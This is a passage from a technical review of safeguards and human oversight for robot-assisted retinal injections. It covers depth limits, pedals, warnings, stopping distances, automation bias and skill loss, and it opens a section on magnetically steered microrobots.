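| Warning by sound or touch | A surgeon not noticing a dangerous distance or angle | Sound tested in patients; vibration only on a model eye |
| Automatic stop or withdrawal | Harm that occurs before a person can react | In use for lasers; research only inside the retina |
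| Manual takeover | A situation the robot cannot handle | In use |
| Recording | The same failure in a later operation | Microscope video is common; detailed robot logs are less established |

### Approving the plan and confirming a step

A plan for a retinal injection consists mostly of a target and a route to it. In the system that Dehghani and colleagues tested on removed pig eyes, the surgeon picks the target in a 3D OCT scan, the software calculates a route, and the robot moves only after the surgeon has approved that route.

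Having the surgeon approve the plan works well for catching a badly chosen target, because the surgeon can see a vessel or a patch of atrophied retina in the way. It works less well for catching misalignment between the robot and the image. If the software has matched their coordinates incorrectly, the plan still looks correct on the screen, but the needle misses the target.

*Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, 2026) describes experiments in which people checked image alignment for robotic spine surgery. They could distinguish larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough for safety. An automated check failed in more than 6% of cases. These results come from surgery on bone, so they are only indirect evidence about retinal surgery.

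An approved plan can also go out of date, so some systems require a second confirmation just before an irreversible step. The UCLA robot described earlier waited for the surgeon to confirm the needle's depth before any dye was injected, and the Bern surgeons scan the head again before the drill passes the facial nerve. Pausing to confirm can keep a needle in the tissue longer, so it is worth the delay only if the surgeon has new information, such as a fresh scan.

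### A pedal that must stay pressed

Some machines move only while a person holds down a pedal or switch. Letting go stops the machine, which protects the patient if the surgeon faints, turns away or has second thoughts. Many industrial robots use a three-position switch, which stops the robot if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a startled person might do either.

The machine's part of the delay can be very short. The KU Leuven arm takes 30 milliseconds to lock, during which a needle moving at 0.3 millimetres per second would travel 9 micrometres. The surgeon takes much longer to react. A pressed pedal also doesn't show that the surgeon is watching the needle.

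Eye surgeons also use pedals for other tasks, so a robot's pedal has to be easy to tell apart from the rest. According to *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries*, the surgeon in the randomised Preceyes trial of injections for bleeding under the retina advanced the needle with a hand controller and injected the drug with a foot control.

### Virtual fixtures

The Preceyes depth limit described earlier is an example of a virtual fixture, a software boundary or guide. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes guidance fixtures, which help the surgeon follow a path or surface, from forbidden-region fixtures, which keep the instrument out of an area. Both make the robot resist movement in some directions more than others.

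Marc de Smet, chief medical officer of the company behind Preceyes, says in ESCRS's *THE BIONIC SURGEON* that a surgeon peeling a membrane can define a plane to avoid hitting the surface below.

The shape of the boundary matters. Suppose it limits only how far the instrument can slide in through the port. If the eye is a sphere 24 millimetres across, the distance from the port to the opposite wall is

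distance = 24 mm × cos *φ*

where *φ* is the angle between the instrument and the line from the port through the centre of the eye. At 30 degrees, tilting the instrument outwards by one more degree brings the wall about 0.2 millimetres closer. If the surgeon had set the limit 100 micrometres above the retina, a tilt of half a degree would be enough to touch it, even though the instrument had not slid in any further.

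In a recording from a Preceyes distance sensor, published in The Ophthalmologist, the retina moves about 40 micrometres with each heartbeat. Arikan and colleagues put the target zone for a subretinal injection at 25 to 30 micrometres thick. A boundary fixed in space therefore cannot reliably stop a needle in the right layer, although it can keep an instrument safely above the retina.

To keep an instrument from moving too close to the retina, the robot has to keep measuring the distance between them and adjusting the limit on the instrument's movement. Cereda, Parrulli and colleagues tested an OCT sensor built into a Preceyes instrument in five patients (*Clinical Evaluation of an Instrument-Integrated OCT-Based Distance Sensor for Robotic Vitreoretinal Surgery*). De Smet told The Ophthalmologist that the team was using the sensor's measurements to limit how far the instrument could move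 towards the retina. He expected this to make subretinal injections much safer and eventually to allow some steps to be automated.

### Limits on force and speed

Limits on force and speed protect tissue from an instrument that is in the right place but pressing too hard or moving too fast. The KU Leuven robot has applied a mild version of these limits in patients by resisting fast hand movements. Needles that measure force inside the eye, and the limits that depend on them, are still experimental.

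A lower speed limit is not always safer, because a slower needle might just push the inner surface of the retina down instead of puncturing it. Arikan and colleagues chose top speeds of 0.3 and 0.4 millimetres per second after preliminary tests, to make sure that the needle could puncture the surface.

### Warnings by sound and touch

A warning leaves the surgeon in control and adds information that the microscope does not show well. Brabant in Business (2018) describes a clinical test at Rotterdam Eye Hospital in which the Preceyes sensor signalled its distance from the retina through sound, like a car's parking sensor. The surgeon could judge distance without looking away from the microscope.

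In 2026, Arbabi and colleagues tested vibration warnings using the handle described earlier, which vibrates until the needle is well aimed. Rapid pulses mean the needle has touched the retina in the wrong place, and a short double burst means it has reached the target. The contact alarm takes priority over the aiming signal.

The researchers simulated the OCT. They put a camera and a mirror inside a model head to film a cutaway eye from the side, then edited the picture to resemble an OCT cross-section. Sixteen students and doctoral candidates steered a needle to a target twice, once with vibration and once without, in random order.

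| Measure | Without vibration | With vibration | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average aiming error | 7.9° | 6.8° | 0.044 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 0.015 |
| Time to reach the target | 87.3 seconds | 87.6 seconds | 0.821 |

With vibration, participants also tended to correct their aim before approaching the retina, whereas without it they often went deeper first. This change may matter more than the modest gain in accuracy, because a correction made far from the retina is less likely to injure it. However, the time participants spent close to the retina with a badly aimed needle did not fall significantly.

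The study can't show whether the warnings prevent injuries, because nobody touched the retina in the wrong place under either condition. The task was also much coarser than a real injection. The software registered contact when the needle came within 0.7 millimetres of the model retina, a distance more than twice the thickness of the central retina, and the model retina did not dent.

Using no vibration to mean "safe" also has a drawback. If the software loses track of the needle and the handle stays still, the surgeon may assume that the aim is good. The system has a separate "unknown" state for this case, but the paper describes no vibration pattern for it.

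### Stopping, taking over and recording

An automatic stop is meant for errors that would do harm before a person could react, but it is also subject to delays. Arikan and colleagues' robot has to capture and process each set of scans, so it acts on information up to about 0.18 seconds old. At 0.3 millimetres per second, the needle travels 55 micrometres in that time. Because the team inserted it at 45 degrees, its depth changes by about 39 micrometres, which is more than the thickness of the target zone.

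The robot reduces this error by slowing down. When the remaining distance is 20% of the retina's thickness, its speed has fallen to 0.06 millimetres per second, and the same delay adds only about 8 micrometres of depth.

Slowing down helps less when the tissue moves suddenly. As the needle breaks through, the dented retina springs back, which leaves the tip deeper below the surface. Arikan and colleagues warn that the robot may react too late, overshoot and damage the pigment epithelium.

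Another weakness of their published speed formula is that it uses the size of the gap between needle and target but not its direction. Under the formula as written, a needle that had overshot by more than 10% of the retina's thickness would keep advancing, although the team's software may handle that case separately.

Manual takeover lets the surgeon handle situations that the designers did not foresee. The Luca robot has an override that immediately gives the surgeon manual control of the instrument, according to Retinal Physician's *robotic system tested in retinal surgery*. The robot's developers are still working on a feature to detect patient movement. In the first trial, all the patients were under general anaesthesia and the team held their heads still with surgical tape.

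If the surgeon takes over while a needle is in the retina, using the robot's controls preserves motion scaling and allows the needle to stay locked in place. Holding the needle directly brings back the tremor and drift that the robot is meant to remove. The safest default is probably for the robot to hold still until the surgeon is ready, unless the eye is moving.

A takeover may involve the whole surgical team. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation study in which 30 people practised detaching a robot from a patient in an emergency. The practice left them better prepared, but the study did not test whether it benefits patients.

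Recording an operation can help a team find the cause of an error, though it can't prevent the error. Video alone may not show whether the surgeon or the robot was moving the needle. Marano and colleagues suggest studying logs of who had control, when control switched and how long the switch took. For a retinal injection, the log would also need the OCT images and the software's estimate of the needle's depth, so that investigators could tell whether an error came from a bad measurement or a bad movement.

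### Subretinal injection under four arrangements

These tools combine in different ways. The table compares four ways of performing the same injection.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who can stop the needle | What happens if the image is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot follows the hand | Surgeon, who can change it at any time | Surgeon, by holding still | Surgeon stops, and the robot can hold the needle in place |
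| The surgeon steers and the robot limits depth | Surgeon, who also sets or accepts the limit | Surgeon at any time; robot at the limit | The limit may be out of date, so the robot should block further advance |
| The robot advances while the surgeon holds a pedal | Surgeon, before the advance begins | Surgeon, by releasing the pedal; robot, if it has its own limits | Surgeon has to notice and let go, unless the robot stops first |
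| The robot carries out an approved plan and stops at set limits | Surgeon, by picking a target or approving one | Robot at its limits; surgeon, if there is a stop control | Robot has to detect the loss and stop |

Surgeons already operate on patients with robots that follow the surgeon's hand. *A soft micron accuracy robot design and clinical validation for retinal surgery* describes ten patients treated in 2023 for bleeding under the retina, with an operator steering the needle through a controller. Losing the image is least dangerous in this arrangement, because the needle doesn't move by itself. In the randomised Preceyes trial, a cataract hid the cannula tip in one patient, and the surgeon finished the injection by hand. The main weakness of this arrangement is that nothing stops a surgeon who has misjudged the depth.

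A depth limit addresses that weakness, and the Preceyes robot can apply one in patients. If the distance sensor fails, keeping the last limit is risky because the retina may have moved, but removing it takes away the surgeon's protection without warning. It would be better for the robot to block the instrument from advancing further, still let the surgeon withdraw it, and sound an alarm.

A robot that advances a needle while the surgeon holds down a pedal would combine the pedal used with excimer lasers and the needle control already shown in laboratory robots. None of the retinal robots in the clinical trials described earlier advanced the needle by itself. The surgeon could stop the robot simply by releasing the pedal, but a frozen image could be more dangerous than a blank one because the needle might still appear to be in the right place and the surgeon might keep pressing. The robot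 should therefore stop as soon as new scans fail to arrive.

Robots have carried out approved plans only in animals and in eyes removed from the body. Dehghani and colleagues found that network faults sometimes dropped slices from the OCT volume, and that a missing slice could look like the needle's shadow. They deleted slices at random during training so that the software would learn to handle the gaps. This makes the robot less likely to misread a damaged image, but it still needs a rule for when an image is too damaged to use.

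Arikan and colleagues' speed formula has no rule for stopping the needle after a missed scan. At 0.3 millimetres per second, a needle that kept moving for a quarter of a second without an image would go about 53 micrometres deeper. Such a rule would be easy to program, but a wrong image is harder to guard against. The team found that its software sometimes misplaced the retinal layers where it had to fill in large areas hidden by the needle. An automatic stop that relies on those layers would then stop the needle at the wrong depth.

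### Meaningful human control

Ficuciello and colleagues' 2019 proposal can be used to judge these arrangements. They borrow the term "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. In surgery, Ficuciello and colleagues require that people have enough time and information to make an informed judgement, and the power to act on it, so that they remain responsible for what the robot does.

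The oversight needed during an operation depends on the robot's level of autonomy. The team uses the 2017 scale from *Science Robotics*, which puts plain teleoperation at Level 0, while LASR puts it at Level 1.

- At Level 0, the surgeon directs every movement, so the team considers control meaningful by design.
- At Level 1, a virtual fixture may resist a movement that the surgeon intends. The surgeon must be able to override it, and should check it more often if software decided where to put it.
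- At Level 2, the surgeon chooses a task, watches the robot perform it and intervenes promptly if necessary.
- At Level 3, the robot proposes a strategy, and the surgeon must understand the reasons for it well enough to compare it with the alternatives.

How closely a surgeon must oversee a robot also depends on the tissue. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone, with STAR, an experimental robot that stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig. They place both at Level 2, but bone keeps its shape while the intestine moves with breathing and blood flow. A surgeon overseeing STAR therefore has to check more often and judge whether the robot has adapted correctly. The retina is also soft and moving, so it needs similarly close oversight.

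By this standard, a robot that follows the surgeon's hand does less well than the team suggests. The surgeon directs every movement, can stop at any point and has plenty of time, but may not know how deep the needle is.

The arrangement with a depth limit comes closest to meeting the standard. The needle moves only when the surgeon moves it, so the surgeon can pause to study a new scan. The difficulty is that a surgeon needs to be able to override the limit if it is in the wrong place, but the limit is there because surgeons can't judge depth well by eye. One compromise would be to allow an override only after the needle has stopped and the surgeon has seen a new image.

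A surgeon who holds down a pedal to keep the robot moving can stop it by releasing the pedal, but the pedal does not provide the time or information needed to decide when to stop. If the OCT image is poor, holding the pedal down is close to approving the robot's movements without being able to judge them.

When a surgeon approves a plan and the robot carries it out, the surgeon has meaningful control over the choice of target, but it is much less certain that this control continues once the needle moves. Insertions by Arikan and colleagues took 2.8 seconds on average. To intervene, a surgeon would have to notice an error and respond within that time, which depends on their reaction time and attention.

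Ficuciello and colleagues accept that requiring human approval could sometimes harm patients. They suggest a new level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which a robot would plan and perform a small task without a human veto. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, where a robot might act faster than a surgeon. This argument does not apply to most subretinal injections, because the surgeon can usually take time before the needle enters the retina.

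The proposal also may not allow less experienced surgeons to do this work. Ficuciello and colleagues point out that only highly experienced microsurgeons may be able to oversee automated microsurgery properly. They ask whether training in oversight could make up for less experience, but do not have an answer.

### What an automated function should declare

Meaningful human control is a useful standard, but it does not specify how much time or information is enough. Marano and colleagues' 2026 review more practically recommends a statement for each automated function of where and under what conditions it should work, how uncertain it is and how it can fail. The statement should also cover how control passes back to people, who may override the function and who is accountable for supervising it.

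Published results on Arikan and colleagues' robot would fill in about half of such a statement. They cover the test conditions, the average depth errors and known failures such as recoil and badly reconstructed layers. The paper doesn't describe a handover plan or override rights, or name an accountable supervisor. Those omissions are reasonable for a laboratory experiment, but they would need to be fixed before anyone used the robot on a patient.

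Cho argues that information about uncertainty should pass between the parts of a system during surgery, because a declaration written beforehand can't show how well the robot is working at a particular moment. Poor alignment would then automatically change how the robot moves and how far people trust its recommendations. An experimental version of STAR already adjusts its autonomy to its confidence, and Cho reports that this reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control. A robot guiding a retinal needle might slow down when the retinal layers become hard to see and stop if they can't be seen at all. This would work only if the robot's confidence fell when its measurements were wrong.

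Marano and colleagues based their proposals on a review of robotic surgery in general, not on tests of microsurgical robots. They say nobody has validated their framework, so it is better used as a checklist of questions for designers than as evidence that a system is safe.

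## Can a supervising surgeon notice an error and stop it in time?

A supervising surgeon has a good chance of catching a bad plan before the needle enters the retina. Once inside, a needle moving at the speeds laboratory robots use can leave the right layer before the surgeon can react. Experiments in image-guided surgery and radiology also suggest that people miss many of a machine's mistakes even when they have plenty of time to look.

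### Stopping distance

A needle keeps moving while the surgeon notices a problem, reacts and waits for the robot to stop:

stopping distance = speed × (time to notice + time to react + system delay) + braking distance

Suppose the three times add up to 0.4 seconds and the needle then stops instantly. It would travel 40 micrometres if it were moving at 0.1 millimetres per second, and 400 micrometres, which is more than the thickness of the retina, if it were moving at 1 millimetre per second.

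Published measurements can replace most of these assumed values. The robot's motors add very little. In the UCLA robot, commands reach the motors in less than a millisecond, and the needle drive can follow movements of up to 13 cycles per second, according to *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures*. If the needle's speed dies away exponentially, it coasts for

speed / (2π × 13)

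or about 4 micrometres at 0.3 millimetres per second. The KU Leuven arm takes 30 milliseconds to lock, so the table below allows 30 milliseconds for the command and the braking together.

Imaging adds more delay. The robot that Arikan and colleagues built acts on information up to 0.18 seconds old, and a surgeon watching the same processed images would be at least that far behind.

The largest delay comes from the human supervisor. Someone waiting for a single obvious signal typically responds in about a quarter of a second, but a supervisor also has to find the problem. Eye tracking during a keyhole surgery task showed that people's eyes move about 0.6 seconds later when they watch the task than when they do it themselves. A supervisor whose attention has wandered needs even longer. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and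 colleagues, 2025) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers of self-driving cars who face no immediate danger.

| Who stops the needle | Total delay | Travel at 0.1 mm/s | Travel at 0.3 mm/s | Travel at 1 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, automatically | 0.21 s | 21 µm | 63 µm | 210 µm |
| Surgeon waiting for one clear signal | 0.46 s | 46 µm | 138 µm | 460 µm |
| Surgeon who first has to find the problem | 1.06 s | 106 µm | 318 µm | 1,060 µm |
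| Surgeon whose attention is elsewhere | 2.11 s | 211 µm | 633 µm | 2,110 µm |

These estimates are rough because the human delays were measured in other tasks. The third row is probably optimistic, since a surgeon who has looked at the right place must still recognise the error.

At 0.3 millimetres per second and the 45-degree angle that Arikan and colleagues used, the tip would sink another 98 micrometres, more than three times the thickness of the target zone, before an alert surgeon stopped it. If the surgeon first had to find the problem, the tip would sink 225 micrometres, almost the full thickness of an average retina.

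### Slower needles, pauses and a moving retina

Moving the needle more slowly would reduce the extra depth. To keep it below 25 micrometres at this angle, the needle could move at up to about 0.08 millimetres per second for the alert surgeon and 0.03 for the one who has to search. Crossing a retina 250 micrometres thick would then take about 5 and 11 seconds respectively, a short time in an operation.

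Unfortunately, a needle that slow might not pierce the retina. The robot could push through the surface quickly and then slow down, but the recoil at puncture is the hardest change in depth for a person to catch.

If the robot instead advances by a fixed step and then waits for approval, the surgeon's reaction time no longer matters, and a wrong command can carry the needle only one step too far. With steps of 10 micrometres, the same crossing would take 36 steps, or about half a minute if the surgeon checks each one in a second. A full OCT volume takes 6 seconds on the microscope that Arikan and colleagues used, so checking one after every step would take more than three and a half minutes, with the needle in the tissue throughout. One or two pauses, for instance just above the surface and just before the target layer, seem more practical.

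Neither remedy deals with the movement of the retina itself. Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation*, cite a measurement in which heartbeat and breathing moved the retina with an amplitude of 81 micrometres about once a second. If the movement is a smooth wave, its top speed is

2π × 1 × 81 ≈ 509 micrometres per second

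(or half that, if the 81 is the full swing). The retina would at times move faster than Arikan and colleagues' needle, so the needle can still end up in the wrong layer after it has stopped.

Wu and colleagues therefore made their robot move with the retina. A neural network uses the last 20 depth readings, about five seconds' worth, to predict the retina's position a quarter of a second ahead. When the retina moved 50 micrometres at 8 breaths a minute, the typical prediction error was 7 micrometres. When it moved 150 micrometres at 10 breaths a minute, the typical error was 34 micrometres and the worst was 137.

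Prediction can cancel out much of the delay when movement is regular, which no human supervisor could do by hand, but it does not help with an irregular movement such as a cough. The insertions in pig eyes were also a fairly easy test, because the stage moved the eyes only at a breathing rhythm, with a top speed of about 42 micrometres per second, roughly a twelfth of the figure above.

The stop control on a robot like this could make the instrument hold still in space, keep following the retina, or withdraw, and a surgeon pressing it would need to know which. The UCLA robot can retract its instrument at up to 15.36 millimetres per second. At that speed, it would back out of the retina at 45 degrees in about 23 milliseconds. If a patient suddenly moves, automatic withdrawal is probably safer than waiting for a person to choose.

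### What the supervisor can perceive

A supervisor does not hold the needle, but this matters little in retinal surgery, where the forces are mostly too small to feel. The supervisor judges depth mainly from OCT.

OCT shows the needle in snapshots. Wu and colleagues' system produced four depth readings a second, and the heartbeat movement described above could shift the retina by up to 115 micrometres between readings. Arikan and colleagues scanned a narrow strip and got about nine readings a second, but the surgeon would not see a vessel or a tear just outside the strip. Even within it, poor alignment between the scan lines and the needle can make the estimated depth of the tip wrong by up to half the needle's thickness.

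*A Feasible Workflow for Retinal Vein Cannulation in Ex Vivo Porcine Eyes* (2024) reports that in retinal vein surgery, the scan may no longer line up with the needle tip after the puncture, and that realigning it takes time. The surgeon can therefore lose sight of the tip just when they need to know whether it is inside the vein.

The view also gets worse as the needle goes in. While Wu and colleagues' robot hovered above the retina of a pig eye, its error averaged 14 micrometres and reached at most 44. Inside the retina, the average rose only to 23, but the largest error was 200. The team says the needle partly blocks the OCT image and makes the software's labelling of the retinal layers less reliable. Some of the 200-micrometre error may be a false reading rather than a real movement. A surgeon who saw the depth jump on the screen would have to work out if the needle had really moved before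 deciding whether to stop.

It would help if the robot reported how uncertain its measurements were. Wu and colleagues' system does some of this before insertion. With the needle about half a millimetre above the retina, it compares its predictions of the retina's movement with the actual movement. If the error exceeds a threshold, or if the needle appears in the lower half of the scan, where it should not be, a person has to reposition the needle and start again. At that distance there is plenty of time to respond safely, but the team describes no equivalent check after insertion.

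*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two ways to decide when a person should step in. The person can watch continuously and decide when to intervene, which is tiring and requires predicting what the robot will do next, or the robot can estimate its own uncertainty and ask for help. The team tested the second approach on a real surgical robot handling soft tissue. In surgery under the retina, a request for help is useful only if the robot has already stopped or moved to safety, because otherwise the needle would keep moving while the surgeon read the message.

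### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Surgical robots often depend on registration, the step that matches the patient's anatomy to a scan. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check it. Five people with engineering backgrounds accepted or rejected matches that software had made between pelvic X-rays and CT scans. A good match had an error below 2 millimetres. Each person judged 12 cases alone, 12 with an AI's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation.

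The explanation included a heat map showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the AI. It also listed the answers that the AI could not rule out, using a method that the team had calibrated to include the right answer about 90% of the time. If it listed both "accept" and "reject", the AI was uncertain.

Adjusted for how common each type of case was, accuracy was 55% for people alone, 71% for people with the AI, 68% for people with the AI and explanations, and 76% for the AI alone. Participants did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong.

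Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure here. About 72% of the matches in the full test set were bad, so someone who rejected every match would have been more accurate than the participants were under any condition. The number of bad matches that get through matters more for safety. By the team's figures, about 45% of the matches that the AI accepted were bad. The human checker's job is to catch these cases, but the participants often missed them.

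The preliminary results suggested that explanations increased trust. The revised abstract, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), reports that people understood the AI better with explanations, but that trust and workload did not differ significantly. The study had five participants, none described as a surgeon, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

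Looking more closely seems to help. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked people's eyes as they judged similar matches. Those who looked at the mismatched areas more often and for longer made smaller errors (*p* = 0.016 and 0.022). The eye tracker failed for 12 of the 22 people recruited, so this correlation comes from only ten people, but it fits with common sense. A supervisor has very little time to look during an insertion that lasts three seconds.

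Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Some of the clearest figures come from radiology. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

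The mammogram readers could take their time over a still image, whereas a retinal surgeon would have a few seconds to judge a moving one, which could make the bias worse. On the other hand, the surgeon would have a real patient on the table, and Cho, Wu and colleagues warn in *Feeling the Stakes* that desk-based studies often lack the realism of an operation. People may check more carefully when a mistake could blind someone, although stress could also narrow their attention.

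### Fading attention and taking over

People are poor at watching passively for long periods and tend to trust automation too much, according to the driving research that Levendovics and colleagues review. A surgeon's attention is unlikely to fade much during a single injection, because the automated part is so short. But it could fade over months, as the surgeon watches hundreds of uneventful injections and gradually stops expecting a failure.

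Surgeons operating from a console can also become so absorbed in the view that they lose track of the rest of the room, as *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes, while the staff at the bedside have less to do and may disengage. This matters in eye surgery under sedation, because an assistant or anaesthetist might notice a patient stirring before the OCT shows any movement.

To take over from the robot, a surgeon needs situation awareness, which researchers divide into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. A retinal surgeon would have to see the needle tip, recognise that it has passed the target layer, and realise that it will reach the pigment epithelium in a fraction of a second.

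Levendovics and colleagues tested takeover with a simulated car steered from a da Vinci console, the controls of a widely used surgical robot. Fifteen drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed text messages while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded, and they had to take control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian stepped in front of the car, leaving three seconds before a collision. In the other two, the alarm was false, and the researchers penalised unnecessary braking.

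Three seconds is a tight limit for a driver, and Arikan and colleagues' insertions averaged only 2.8 seconds. The false alarms also matter, because stopping a retinal needle unnecessarily leaves it in moving tissue. The console also has a sensor that detects whether the operator's head is in place. A retinal robot could use a similar sensor to avoid advancing when nobody is looking, though a head in the right position does not guarantee attention.

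Surgical researchers have done much less of this testing. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover and says that researchers rarely assess handover in automated surgery. In a useful experiment, researchers would freeze the display during a simulated injection and ask retinal surgeons how deep the needle was and what they expected it to do next.

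### Losing the skill to take over

A surgeon who mostly supervises gets less practice at operating. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

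The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors spotted something, not how well they moved an instrument. The risk is still worth taking seriously because the doctors were experienced and the change appeared within months.

How much this applies to the retina depends on the task. Autonomy in surgery usually covers single tasks rather than whole operations, according to *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*. Surgeons whose robot inserts the needle would still remove the vitreous and handle instruments inside the eye, but they would get less practice at the one step they might have to take over. With vein cannulation, less skill would be lost because few surgeons ever learned to do it by hand, but for the same reason few could take over. Regular manual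 cases or simulator sessions would probably help, though they would use some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

### Weak safeguard or essential check?

This evidence suggests that a human supervisor is a weak safeguard at this scale, and Cho's 2026 review of bone and brain surgery lends that some support. Current robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking that it still lines up with the patient, so an alignment error leads to a misplaced instrument unless someone notices it. The registration experiments above suggest that people often miss such errors.

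The same review also gives the best argument for the other side, which is that experienced surgeons notice and compensate for subtle misalignments that a robot would act on. *A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) goes further, arguing that human oversight should grow as robots become more autonomous. Surgeons will do less of the operating themselves, but machines that act on the physical world can cause harm in ways people don't anticipate, and staff still have to position the patient and the robot. This is a good argument that somebody needs to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can do it well.

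The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different errors. A surgeon choosing an injection site has minutes to think and may know things the software doesn't, such as an old scar or a previous operation. The Bern surgeons who abandoned the cochlear drill had a new scan and a stationary instrument. A surgeon watching a needle cross the retina has no time to think and usually no new information.

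| Error | Time to catch it | Most promising safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Target over a vessel or badly wasted retina | Minutes | Surgeon |
| Robot and image out of alignment | Minutes, but hard to see | Automatic check above the retina, with the surgeon reviewing failures |
| Patient starting to wake or move | Sometimes seconds | Staff watching the patient, backed by automatic withdrawal |
| Needle going too deep | Usually under a second | Automatic stop |
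| Image that is wrong but looks right | Unpredictable | A second, independent measurement |

### Fast stops, slow judgement and a shared image

The natural compromise is to let the robot handle the fast errors and the surgeon the slow ones. Some evidence supports sharing the work this way. Cho's review describes a system for drilling screw holes in the spine that combined shared control with touch feedback, an overlay on the surgeon's view and a model of the surgeon's visual attention. It outperformed both a human and a robot working alone. However, bone is a much easier material to work on, and the surgeon was helping to steer rather than just supervising.

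The compromise works best if the robot and the surgeon make different mistakes. Suppose an automatic stop misses 5% of dangerous errors and the surgeon misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both fail in

0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

of cases. Now suppose that in 3% of dangerous errors the OCT image is wrong in a way that fools them both. The combined failure rate becomes

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 4%

With these illustrative numbers, training the surgeon to miss 10% instead of 20% would lower the total only to about 3.5%, because most of the remaining failures come from the shared image.

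The needle's shadow hides part of the pigment epithelium, and the software fills in the missing part. If it draws that part 50 micrometres too deep, the automatic stop lets the needle go 50 micrometres too far. The surgeon has no reason to intervene, because the screen shows a smooth line with the needle safely above it.

The robot that Wang and colleagues tested on chicken embryos has a similar weakness, because it uses the same OCT images to guide its punctures and to check them. A surgeon checking those images would help only if the surgeon interpreted them more accurately than the network.

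A better display could solve part of the problem by showing the raw image beside the processed one and marking the stretches that the software had filled in. The robot's position sensors provide a partly independent check. Wu and colleagues trust them more than the image for locating the needle, because their robot repeats a position to within 3 micrometres. But these sensors can't detect where the retina is, so they would not reveal that the image showed a layer in the wrong place. A force sensor on the needle could at least confirm contact and puncture without using light.

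Many surgeons inject salt solution before the drug, which gives them another check and enough time to act on it. While the needle is held in place, the surgeon can watch for a blister through the microscope, without relying on the software's identification of the layers. If no blister appears, the surgeon can stop before wasting the drug. This check catches a needle that is too shallow much better than one that is too deep, because a needle that is too deep may already have injured the pigment epithelium.

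## How can people oversee an untethered robot inside the body?

People can oversee an untethered robot fairly well in tissue, where it moves slowly and tends to stay put if it loses power. In an artery, blood can carry the robot several centimetres before anyone reacts. Nobody can take hold of it, and switching off the steering magnets may set it adrift, so most of the oversight has to happen before release.

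Microrobots are devices from a few micrometres to a few millimetres across that move inside the body without a rigid connection to the outside. Engineers want them because catheters are often too wide and stiff for very narrow, winding vessels, as *Magnetic microrobots for precision medicine* explains. A microrobot could also release a drug exactly where the patient needs it and spare the rest of the body.

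### Steering with magnets

Most designs contain magnetic material and get their power from magnets outside the patient. A rotating magnetic field turns the robot, so it can roll along a surface or screw itself forward. A field that is stronger on one side pulls the robot that way:

force = magnetic moment × field gradient

The magnetic moment is the strength of the robot's own magnetism, and the gradient is how quickly the outside field changes with distance.

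*Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2025) describes a gelatine capsule 1.69 millimetres wide that holds iron oxide for steering, tantalum to make it visible on X-rays, and a drug. At the strongest gradient the team's magnets can produce, 1 tesla per metre, the calculated pull on the capsule is about 72 micronewtons, roughly the weight of 7 milligrams. The field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance to the magnet cuts the field to an eighth.

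Rolling moved the capsule at up to 0.37 centimetres per second, which is fast enough for the slow-moving fluid around the brain. Pulling worked against flows of up to 21.2 centimetres per second. But blood in the internal carotid artery, which supplies the brain, flows at about 37 centimetres per second, too fast for the magnets to hold the capsule in place. The team instead lets the blood carry the capsule and uses the magnets to pull it into the right branch at each fork. In a bench test with a single fork, this worked more than 95% of the time at flows of up to 84 centimetres per second. A real route may have several forks. With a 95% success rate at each fork, a capsule would get through three of them about 86% of the time.

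Stanford's milli-spinner swims much faster. It is a hollow cylinder 2.5 millimetres wide with spiral fins, and a rotating field spins it like a propeller. Lu, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Magnetic Milli-Spinner for Robotic Endovascular Intervention*, measured 44 centimetres per second in a liquid about as thick as arterial blood. The robot faces upstream, so

speed downstream = blood speed − swimming speed

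The operator lets the robot drift towards a clot by spinning it slightly too slowly to hold its position against the flow, then spins it faster to bring it back. Blood in the internal carotid flows at an average of 20 to 30 centimetres per second but peaks at about 60. With each heartbeat, the robot could briefly slip backwards at up to 16 centimetres per second, although it would move forward between peaks.

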